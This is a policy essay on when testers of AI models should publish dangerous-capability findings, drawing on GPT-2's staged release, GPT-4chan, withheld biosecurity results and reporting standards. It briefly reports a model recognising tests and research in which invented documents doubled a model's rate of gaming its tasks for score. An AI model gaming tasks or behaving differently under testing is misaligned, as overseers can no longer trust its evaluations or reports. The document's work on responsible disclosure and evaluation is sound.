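Shevlane and Dafoe then ask the same two questions about defenders. They also ask whether more people would work on a solution if they knew of the problem, whether an effective solution is possible, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it. Publishing a warning achieves little if the danger was already obvious, or if the companies that need to act have strong research teams and would have found it anyway.

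Information meant for defenders may also help attackers. Researchers built Grover, an AI system that writes fake news articles, and a detector for its output. When they used the detector to filter the articles, those that got through were harder to detect. A tester who publishes a list of questions that get past a provider's filter creates a similar problem, because the provider can use the list to improve the filter, but attackers can use it to bypass the filter.

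Researchers often argue that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing, or because earlier papers already contain most of it. The calculation leaves this argument out because Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard it and ask which decision they would want everyone in the field to make. Otherwise, ten groups could all publish because each expects the others to, without any of them feeling responsible.

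This works well as a rule for a profession, but it is too strict as a description of what a single paper does. If a method is already in every textbook, another description helps attackers very little, except by drawing attention to the method. A tester should probably consider what other people have already published, but ignore guesses about what they will publish.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that a significant fraction of AI publications will do more to help misuse than to prevent it, and that this will be more common in AI than in computer security. They consider only security, and accept that the wider benefits of science may still justify publication.

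Their conclusion also applies less directly to tests of open-weight models than to most AI research. An attacker can download the model whether or not anyone publishes a test of it. A published test reveals that the model has a certain ability, and sometimes includes the prompts or settings that bring it out. Those prompts and settings are usually more useful to an attacker than knowing the ability exists, and less useful to the public. A tester can therefore remove much of the danger by publishing the score without them.

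### Three cases

The factors give fairly clear answers in simple cases. In the first case below, a tester reports that a model answered 85 per cent of the questions in a biology test. In the second, a model can exploit a flaw in a named program, and the program's maker has a patch ready. In the third, a model has given a tester a complete procedure for causing a serious harm that nobody knows how to prevent.

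| Factor | Overall score | Named flaw with a patch | Full procedure, no fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Yes, if they run the same test | Quite possibly | Only the most skilled |
| Can attackers use it? | Hardly | Yes, on computers without the patch | Yes |
| Can defenders use it? | Yes, to set priorities | Yes, by installing the patch | Hardly |
| Does a fix exist? | The score reveals no specific weakness | Yes | No |
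| Sensible decision | Publish | Publish once most users have the patch | Withhold the procedure |

Each decision has exceptions. A score is riskier to publish if the tester breaks it down finely enough to show which model is most useful for a particular weapon. A patch may never reach old hospital equipment whose manufacturer has gone out of business. A tester who withholds a procedure may still need to warn a health agency that the model can produce it.

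The third case also meets a test that Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security proposed in Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* in 2018. He suggested suppressing a harmful finding if it is hard to discover but easy to reproduce. These same conditions make the Goldilocks zone large. In the same article, Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, argued for publishing harmful research together with a discussion of technologies or policies that could reduce the damage. His approach suits the flaw with a patch much better than the procedure without a fix, which may have no remedy to discuss.

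### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Withholding evidence is harder to defend when it is also the reason for a new law. This came up in 2023, when 1a3orn criticised the public evidence that open-weight models could help people make biological weapons. A SecureBio employee replied that researchers in the field had formed their views partly from things they couldn't share. A realistic account of how an amateur could recreate a pandemic virus might convince a sceptic, but it might also help someone do it. If the employee is right, the public papers look weak partly because the researchers left out their best evidence.

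The employee also saw the drawback of keeping examples secret. If a researcher misunderstands one, people who haven't seen it can't correct the mistake.

1a3orn agreed that this was a drawback and called it very unfortunate, but argued that an organisation that wants laws passed because of secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, evidence, funding and bias. In 1a3orn's view, it should state its public arguments clearly enough for others to disprove them, explain what evidence would show that models don't add to the risk, and invite trusted opponents to work with it and pay them for their time.

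1a3orn's standard is demanding, but a calculation with invented numbers suggests why it is reasonable. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a certain kind of model is dangerous. An honest research group would report secret evidence of danger 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and, because people make mistakes, 45 per cent of the time if it weren't. After hearing such a report, the legislator should think the chance of danger is:

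(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.45) = 0.33

A sincere claim from honest people raises the estimate only from 20 to 33 per cent. If independent reviewers would catch four out of five mistaken reports and approve all the correct ones, a report that passed their review would raise it to 71 per cent. The legislator doesn't have to see the evidence in either case, because the size of the increase depends on how likely someone would have been to stop a false alarm.

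How much proof the legislator needs also depends on the proposal. A one-in-three chance of danger could easily justify paying for better disease surveillance, which is useful anyway, but it is a much weaker basis for banning the release of models that thousands of researchers and companies use.

The cryptography discoveries are an example of officials issuing a warning without giving evidence. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes how three American government bodies announced on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), told operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to the new standards. The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms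 new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

Outside experts could only guess what had been discovered. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, Eamonn Postlethwaite, a lecturer in cryptography at King's College London, lists three quite different discoveries that would fit the official advice. No public information made any of them more or less plausible, and he expected a lot of baseless speculation.

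*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes the speculation that soon followed. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that the two most common kinds of web encryption were affected, while a former NSA official thought everyone was reading too much into the announcements. Soghoian, who works on privacy and security, worries that frightened organisations will break important systems by rushing to replace their encryption. Another expert tried to deduce the secret from the list of encryption methods that the NSA had told operators to remove. The NSA didn't say in its guidance that anyone had broken these methods, but it is hard to tell people what to replace without hinting at what is wrong.

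The secrecy had a reasonable purpose, and the warning was useful without the method because an organisation can switch to the new standards without knowing how to attack the old ones. But the public had to trust the NSA about how serious the problem was, and Soghoian notes that nobody outside the agency can tell whether it already knew of the weaknesses and kept quiet. Naming the affected algorithms would have let outside experts give better advice, though it would also have shown attackers where to look.

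### Trusted reviewers

One compromise is to show the sensitive evidence to a few outside experts and let them publish their verdict. Anthropic did this in November 2026 with a different set of results, about a possible weakness in the newer encryption standards. It gave the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, two weeks before publication.

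On the day the results came out, the panel published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It concluded that, against the current standards, the new attack would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were themselves far from practical. It advised organisations to continue moving to those standards. So readers who couldn't follow the mathematics had an independent opinion from the start, and organisations had less reason to abandon their plans.

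This was an easy case for reviewers, because everyone could soon check their opinion against the published results. Review is more important, and more difficult, when the evidence will stay secret. Soghoian wants officials to brief independent cryptographers about the undisclosed weaknesses and allow them to speak. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who already know have sworn secrecy and would risk losing access if they spoke publicly. Soghoian also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has proposed security clearances for future AI research on cryptography and a "first look" at the findings. Reviewers can't easily contradict an agency if they need its permission to work.

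Reviewers add little credibility to a secret claim unless they are free to announce that they aren't convinced. The organisation making the claim shouldn't choose all of them, and some should be people who doubted the claim beforehand, as 1a3orn suggested. Even then, each extra reviewer increases the risk that the details will leak.

CIRG also asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. It took Anthropic's failure to find a better attack on one family of encryption systems as meaningful evidence that the family is secure. Independent testers could report the same information. A report that a model failed at a dangerous task after 200 hours of serious effort gives attackers little help, and without such reports the public hears mainly about the alarming results.

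Lone testers rarely have a panel of experts to consult, but they can ask a few knowledgeable people from different organisations whether to publish, describing the type of finding without giving the details.

### How publication wears out a test

Aside from any help it gives attackers, publishing a test can make later results less reliable. Developers may collect the test with their training data, and later models may memorise the answers. Suppose a model can answer 60 per cent of a 1,000-question test unaided, but has also memorised the answers to 250 questions chosen at random. It gets those 250 right, along with 60 per cent of the other 750, and scores 70 per cent. A reader would mistake the extra ten points for a gain in dangerous knowledge. Published scenarios can also teach a model to recognise a test, as Kimi K3 did in Agarwal's audit.

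Testers can slow the spread of test questions into training data by publishing only a sample. A model that does much better on the published questions than on the private ones was probably trained on the published ones. But outsiders can't check the private questions, and testing a hosted model means sending them to the host. Testers can avoid sending them by running an open-weight model on their own hardware.

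Descriptions of bad behaviour may even encourage it in models trained on them. Anthropic researchers trained models on invented documents claiming that the company's model Claude often games its tasks to get a higher score. In the largest model they studied, this roughly doubled the rate of such behaviour. This is only a weak reason for testers not to publish, because the documents totalled more than 100 million words and Anthropic's standard safety training removed the effect.

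### Why one publisher is enough

A careful tester may withhold a finding that someone else then publishes. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this will happen too often even if everyone means well. One person or group can publish a finding no matter how many others have chosen to withhold it. In the late 1970s, for example, only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear policy.

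The model behind this is simple. Several people independently estimate whether publishing would do more good than harm, and each publishes if the answer seems to be yes. Their estimates contain random errors, too high as often as too low. If publication would in fact be harmful, and each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of N people publishes is:

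P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the true harm of publishing is as large as a typical error in estimating it (one standard deviation). Each person who could publish then has about a 16 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is about 50 per cent with four people, 82 per cent with ten and 97 per cent with 20. It rises with the size of the group because the outcome depends on the most optimistic person.

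Open weights make this worse, because nobody knows how many people are testing a downloaded model.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People who have made the same discovery can compare their reasoning before anyone acts, though they may not know about each other, and sharing the discovery may itself be dangerous. A person deciding without consulting others can require a larger margin of benefit before publishing. In one version of their model, a sole decision-maker should act if the estimated net benefit is above zero. With two decision-makers, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, only if it is above 1.

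A vote can further reduce the risk of wrongly publishing if the people involved can find each other. If five people each have a 16 per cent chance of wrongly favouring publication and each decides separately, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one will publish. If they publish only when at least three are in favour, that chance falls to about 3 per cent, as long as their errors are independent.

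Requiring everyone to agree would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person would decide. Suppose the earlier example were changed so that publication did as much good as it previously did harm. If four reviewers each had a veto, they would block publication about half the time. A tester who needs approval from a developer, an employer and a government agency may face a similar problem.

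The unilateralist's curse also explains why one tester's decision not to publish achieves little by itself. Suppose 20 people have found the same dangerous procedure and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of publishing it. The chance that it becomes public is then 64 per cent. If one of them decides never to publish, that chance falls only to 62 per cent. But if all 20 adopt a rule that cuts each person's chance of publishing to 1 per cent, it falls to 18 per cent.

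## What publication rules have been tried, and how did they work?

A shared rule about publication works only if most of the people who could publish follow it. AI developers and researchers have tried four main practices since 2019. In a staged release, a developer publishes weaker versions of a model first and the full version later. In community sanction, other researchers condemn a release, which may push the website hosting it to take it down. Researchers can also withhold detail, publishing a result without the parts that would help someone misuse it. Under managed access, they share those parts only with applicants a reviewer has approved.

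| Practice and main example | What people withheld | From whom | For how long | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release: GPT-2, 2019 | Larger versions of the model | Everyone except a few research partners | Nine months | The developer |
| Community sanction: GPT-4chan, 2022 | The model, after its release | Users of one website | Indefinitely | The website, under public pressure |
| Withholding detail: the 2023 hackathon | Most of the route to obtaining a virus | The public | Indefinitely | The authors |
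| Managed access: a 2025 paper on protein design | Sensitive data and code | Anyone without approval | Until the risk subsides | A committee of experts |

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote much more coherent text than earlier ones. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's staff feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, so the company published only the smallest of four versions and some of the code.

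OpenAI also wanted to set a precedent. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's thesis, draws on interviews with many of the people involved. It quotes a senior member of the company who thought labs had to start changing their publication norms while doing so still seemed like a joke, so that they would be ready a few years later, when it mattered.

Many researchers were unimpressed. AI usually advances in small steps, and one critic joked on Twitter that GPT-2 was apparently dangerous because it had beaten the previous best score on a standard test by 0.8 points. Others thought OpenAI was advertising. Shevlane explains that this suspicion is hard to avoid because a powerful new ability is grounds for both alarm and scientific credit, so a lab that warns people about its own work also seems to praise it. Independent testers who announce a frightening result have the same problem.

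| 2019 | What OpenAI released | What other groups did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | The makers of Grover, the fake-news generator, published their training code but not their largest generator |
| June | | Connor Leahy announced a copy of the full GPT-2, then decided not to release it |
| August | 774 million | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen released a copy of the full GPT-2 |
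| September | | Salesforce released a slightly larger model, and the Grover team released its largest generator |
| November | 1.5 billion | |

OpenAI used the delay to study misuse. In research by its partners at Cornell University, 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the New York Times. A person had chosen some of the better GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would. OpenAI also found that software for detecting machine-written text was right at most about 95 per cent of the time, but a working system would probably need to be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

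Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. Someone with bad intentions could not have downloaded a comparable model until about four to seven months after the first announcement. People could download such models by November, but when OpenAI reviewed the evidence that month, the feared flood of machine-written disinformation had not appeared. Nobody can tell whether the delay prevented any harm.

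### Two copies and two decisions

Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June 2019 that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone changed his mind. The work had taken him about 200 hours and used free computing from Google, which he valued at about $43,000. He told Shevlane that he had assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and that the secrecy had made GPT-2 more tempting to copy.

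OpenAI's staff called Leahy almost at once and told him more about how people might misuse the model. This made him less confident, but he still planned to publish. Then he spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of future AI. Shlegeris thought that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that it was important for researchers to get used to letting one another delay releases now, before anyone built something really dangerous. Leahy agreed immediately, and six days after his first post he announced that he would keep his copy private.

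By then Leahy was not giving up much, because he had discovered with OpenAI's help that his copy was far worse than the original, as he explained in *Addendum*. On one test, his copy had a perplexity of 109.5, compared with 8.6 for OpenAI's model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely candidates a model has for the next word. He doubted that his copy was as dangerous as even the smallest version of GPT-2, though he thought someone might use it as a shortcut to a better copy.

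On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *The Hacker Learns to Trust* called Leahy's decision purely symbolic and suspected that he had listened partly because important people had treated him with respect. That may be true, but his procedure was good. He published his reasons and a release date, asked for objections, and read them before doing anything irreversible. Another commenter thought he should have written to OpenAI privately first, but Shlegeris said he got in touch only because Leahy had made his plan public.

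Gokaslan and Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no experience of language models, made a copy of GPT-2 that was almost as good as the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost of training it at about $50,000 in cloud computing. They argued that there was little point in withholding the model when so many people could copy it, and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text.

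The ease of copying the full GPT-2 is a weaker argument for releasing a copy than it looks. Before August, a propagandist who wanted the model had to rebuild it, which took patience and $50,000 of computing. Afterwards, the same person could simply download it. Even if many people could have made a copy, it doesn't follow that many would have made one and given it away.

The two students built their copy from Grover's code. The Grover team had supported OpenAI's approach by holding back its largest generator, but the code it published made that approach easier to defeat. Anyone who withholds one part of a project should therefore check how easily others could rebuild it from the rest.

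The students had emailed GPT-2's creators for technical advice and got no reply, and they never discussed their plans with OpenAI's policy staff. A conversation like Leahy's might have changed their minds. They also used free computing from the same Google programme as Leahy, so Google was helping them go ahead while OpenAI was asking the field to wait. Google's staff asked them to release the model quietly, because Leahy's project had attracted too much attention. Gokaslan told Shevlane that GPT-2 was good marketing for Google's chips, which were at first by far the easiest to train it on.

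OpenAI's example did influence some other developers. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing AI models, decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model of its own, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. But OpenAI could not reward developers who waited or penalise those who didn't, and by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. A norm that depends on everyone's restraint can fail even when nearly everyone agrees with it. If six such groups each had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all six would do so would be only 53 per cent.

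Any delay is also temporary, because copying a model gets cheaper over time. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) put the cost of training a GPT-2-class model at around $20, about 1/2,500 of the students' estimate.

### GPT-4chan and the letter

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on posts from a message board notorious for racist and other hateful content. He let bots running on the model write more than 30,000 posts on the same board without telling its users they were talking to a machine. He also put the model on Hugging Face, where anyone could download it.

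Hugging Face changed its position twice within days. Its chief executive first said, in a discussion on the site titled *Decision to Post*, that the company would leave the model up as long as its description carried clear warnings and nobody could try it in a browser. He thought it could help researchers study hateful text. After complaints, the company quickly added a feature that made users accept conditions before downloading, and soon afterwards it blocked the model completely. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times and put copies elsewhere, according to The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI.

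Kilcher asked what he could do to make the model available again. In the resulting thread, *Conditions for availability*, the company's staff replied that they had found no licence or access control that would ensure people used it only for research. They added that Kilcher had contacted them a few weeks before the release, and that in hindsight they should have asked him to wait. The chief executive had already admitted in *Decision to Post* that the company, like most of the field, had barely begun to deal with ethics reviews.

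On 21 June two Stanford professors, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, circulated an open letter condemning what Kilcher had done. By 5 July it had 360 signatures, including those of the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft. The signatories accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on hateful text, but objected to Kilcher using his to deceive people on the message board. They also acknowledged that AI researchers had no agreed norms for releasing and using such models. They were therefore judging him partly by unwritten rules, although the rule against experimenting on people without their consent is much older than AI.

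Kilcher argued that nobody had shown a concrete case of harm and that older models could do the same things. The Gradient replied that he had made a hateful bot easier to build, and that he could have asked researchers to email him for a copy. A lack of documented harm after a few days is weak evidence that the model was harmless, since the targets of anonymous abuse rarely know which model wrote it.

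Another objection was that hundreds of professionals had ganged up on one person. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* called this "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Independent testers have reason to worry about this kind of response, because they have no employer to defend them if colleagues misread a controversial test. But sanctions can also harm the people who impose them. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher who had raised the alarm about the model, received a stream of transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned.

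The sanction came too late to recall the model. It may have discouraged later releases, but nobody can count releases that didn't happen. This kind of sanction probably has the most effect on people who need other researchers' good opinion. Kilcher's video had received 143,000 views and a mostly friendly response from his audience.

### Publishing the result without the details

In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported that an AI system for designing medicines had proposed about 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in less than six hours. They described the work in general terms but withheld the list of molecules, which Bostrom would call a data hazard. They acknowledged that deleting the molecules would not erase the knowledge of how to generate them again. They accepted what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, the risk of revealing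 that such a system can be misused this way, because they wanted other chemists to realise that their own tools had the same weakness.

This was a reasonable compromise, but it left readers with a dramatic number they couldn't check. The researchers had not made any of the molecules, so the count relied on software predictions of toxicity. Other specialists could have examined a sample in private and estimated how many of the predictions were plausible. Publishing that estimate would not have revealed any structures.

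The paper on the 2023 hackathon left out most of the route to obtaining a virus and the checklist used to score participants. As a result, outsiders couldn't judge how hard the checklist items were to find. They also couldn't run the search-only group that the study lacked and score it in the same way.

The authors could have strengthened the hackathon's evidence without revealing any secrets, though critics sometimes treated its secrecy and its weak evidence as the same problem. For example, they could have run a search-only group and reported that its members found an average of six items out of ten, compared with seven for people with the model. Readers would then have learned most of what they needed to know about uplift without seeing the items.

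### Managed access to a study of DNA screening

During the GPT-4chan dispute, Oakden-Rayner suggested controlling access to risky models the way hospitals control access to medical data. Researchers who want such data often have to register, describe their project and sign an agreement. The Grover team had tried something similar in 2019 with its largest generator, but its checks were minimal. The lead author searched for an applicant's name on Google and looked for signs such as a university email address.

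A much more careful version accompanied a paper in *Science* in October 2025. Researchers led by Microsoft had found that AI protein-design tools could produce altered forms of dangerous proteins. Companies that make DNA to order check customers' requests for dangerous sequences, and some of the altered forms got past these checks. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the researchers dealt with the discovery.

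The researchers started in late 2023 and followed the model of coordinated disclosure used in computer security. For ten months they worked in confidence with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, and developed improvements to the screening software. They delayed publication until companies had widely adopted the improvements. Microsoft dates the first public version of the research to December 2024, ten months before the paper appeared in *Science*.

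The researchers also asked government agencies and biosecurity experts how much to publish. Some wanted everything in the open so that others could repeat and build on the work, while others wanted to reveal as little as possible. The researchers settled on a system run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit:

- The data and code are in several tiers according to how dangerous they are, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.
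- Applicants give their identity, their affiliation and what they plan to do with the material.
- A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request.
- Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.
- IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes.

Microsoft funded an endowment to keep the system running permanently. The company believes this was the first tiered-access system for managing an information hazard that a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed.

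The delay worked well because a fix existed and only a fairly small number of DNA companies had to install it. A tester who finds that a downloaded model gives good advice about a weapon usually has neither advantage. The access system is easier to copy, since a committee can review requests for almost any kind of sensitive material. The system can't guarantee that approved applicants will keep their promises, which is why Hugging Face gave up on access controls for GPT-4chan. But it can turn away people with no plausible research purpose, and it leaves a record of who received what.

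It is too early to judge how well the system serves other scientists. Microsoft's account gives no figures for how many people have applied, how long they waited or how many the committee refused. Requiring an affiliation could also shut out independent researchers with a good reason to check the work. Few teams can pay for a permanent archive, and academics get little career credit for maintaining one.

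### What three sets of reporting rules ask for

In mid-2019, during GPT-2's staged release, OpenAI began working on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members from companies, universities and charities. The Partnership published *Managing the Risks of AI Research* in 2021, with six recommendations. Individual researchers should disclose more in their papers and make it normal to discuss the possible harmful consequences of their work. Research leaders should review those consequences early and praise people who identify them. Journals and conferences should consider those consequences in peer review and set up a separate review for risky papers.

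These recommendations cover AI research in general, but two later sets of rules deal directly with tests for dangerous capabilities. One is *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading AI developers. The other is STREAM (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for how developers should report chemical and biological tests when they release a model.

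| Rules | What should be public |
|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Possible harmful consequences, alongside the usual results |
| Frontier Model Forum | The research question, general methods, type of participants, models tested, main results and limitations |
| STREAM | Why the test matters for a real threat, how testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, scores with their uncertainty, a baseline for comparison, and what the developer concluded |

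The Forum recommends sorting information into three tiers. The public should get the items in the table, full results from public benchmarks, and a sample question with any dangerous details removed. Detailed descriptions of threats and methods, and the techniques used to improve a model's performance, should go only to trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and known researchers. Specific ways of exploiting a model should go only to those who need them, such as the developer, until someone fixes the problem or a set period (for example, 12 months) has passed.

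Fixes to an open-weight model won't reach copies that people have already downloaded, so the set period matters more. A year later, better open-weight models will usually be available, so details about the old one will matter less. But the same exploit may also work on its successors.

Under the Forum's cautious approach, testers should share information with a wider audience only when they are highly confident that doing so won't create a hazard. This suits instructions for misuse better than it suits methods, because sharing too little about a method can also do harm. An untrustworthy score can lead governments to ignore a real danger or restrict a harmless model. The Forum also cites commercial confidentiality, not just safety, as a reason for keeping some datasets private.

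What a tester should publish also depends on the result. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish only a general risk level. This makes sense for a single report, but across many reports, readers can infer a result from how little is published. Suppose a company publishes full details for nine models that lack a dangerous ability and two sentences about a tenth. Readers will guess that the tenth model has the ability, and they will have the least evidence about the most important result. A tester can reduce this problem by deciding before the test what it will publish regardless of the result.

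### Could a lone tester follow these rules?

A person working alone can follow much of the three sets of rules. Discussing harmful consequences, for example, takes no special resources. Most of the Forum's public tier is ordinary good reporting, and it allows testers to publish results from public benchmarks in full. Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 would have met much of that tier, but its limitations section was empty.

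STREAM is more demanding, though a lone tester can still use it as a checklist. Reporting the number of questions, the settings and a confidence interval takes an hour or two. A human baseline is much more expensive, because the tester has to recruit and pay experts. The tester can instead use a test with a published expert score, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, and say how the conditions differed. If no baseline exists, the tester can compare the model with an older one that anyone can still download, which gives some evidence about marginal risk.

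The harder part is deciding what is too dangerous to publish. Each set of rules depends at some point on the judgement of other people, whether research managers, journal reviewers or a trusted network. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, reviewed how biology, computer security and nuclear research handle dangerous information, and recommended that AI labs set up review boards drawn from their safety and security teams. A volunteer has no such teams, and one who knows a lot about software but little about biology may not notice that a sample question reveals dangerous information.

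Some of the other recommendations are easier to adapt. One is for researchers to complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing, which one person can do. Another is to store sensitive findings in a private archive that records the date. Researchers could then prove later that they were first, which would remove one motive for rushing to publish.

A lone tester can get the same proof without an archive by publishing a cryptographic hash of the full report. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. Readers can't reconstruct the report from the hash. If the tester later shows the report to a reviewer, the reviewer can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has altered the report since the tester published the hash.

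The Forum's trusted networks are the biggest obstacle for newcomers, who may not know any of the government agencies, other developers or trusted researchers it gives as examples of suitable members. Without such contacts, a tester has to either publish findings that belong in a trusted network or keep them secret. Organisations like IBBIS could help by accepting sensitive reports from unaffiliated testers, as well as requests from scientists who want to read them.

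### What testers can usually publish, and where practice differs

In most cases a tester can safely publish the design of the test, the comparison group, the overall results, their uncertainty and the test's limits. An invented report of a small trial shows how much this tells the reader:

- **Design:** 40 biology undergraduates had two hours to write a plan for a harmless laboratory task.
- **Comparison:** A random half used an open-weight model and a search engine, and the rest used only the search engine.
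- **Result:** Graders who didn't know who had used the model gave average scores of 5.1 out of 10 with it and 4.2 without it.
- **Uncertainty:** The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to 2.1.
- **Limits:** Nobody carried out a plan, and the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

A reader can see that the model may have helped, that the evidence is weak and that a larger trial would be worthwhile, but almost none of this is useful to an attacker. The main exception is a result so specific that the summary itself points to a weapon or a weakness, for example by naming the one task on which a model gave outstanding help.

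Among other things, testers and organisations still disagree about whether to name the model in a report. The Forum normally wants reports to name it, but not if that would show attackers which model has a weakness that significantly increases biological risk. Elsewhere it allows testers to name a model that is already public, partly so that outside experts can work on the problem. Its advice for an open-weight model with a serious weakness is therefore unclear. Naming models helps companies choose between them, but may also help attackers do so.

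STREAM calls for developers to describe publicly how they elicited a model's capabilities, but the Forum's experts couldn't agree on this. They suggested that reports could give the hours spent and the general approach, with the details shared only in trusted networks. That seems a sensible minimum for a lone tester, as long as at least one person who can check the details receives them.

Practice also differs on uplift studies. The Forum wants the detailed methods of these studies kept private or shared only within trusted networks. Yet Hong and colleagues published the design of their laboratory trial in some detail, which was safer because participants worked on harmless substitutes. Publishing the design also let readers judge how little the main result could rule out.

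Nobody has settled how long to withhold details either. OpenAI took nine months to release all of GPT-2, the Forum suggests a year for some weaknesses, and IBBIS can release material whenever the risk subsides. The hackathon paper sets no date. Testers who withhold something could at least announce when they will reconsider and who will help them decide.
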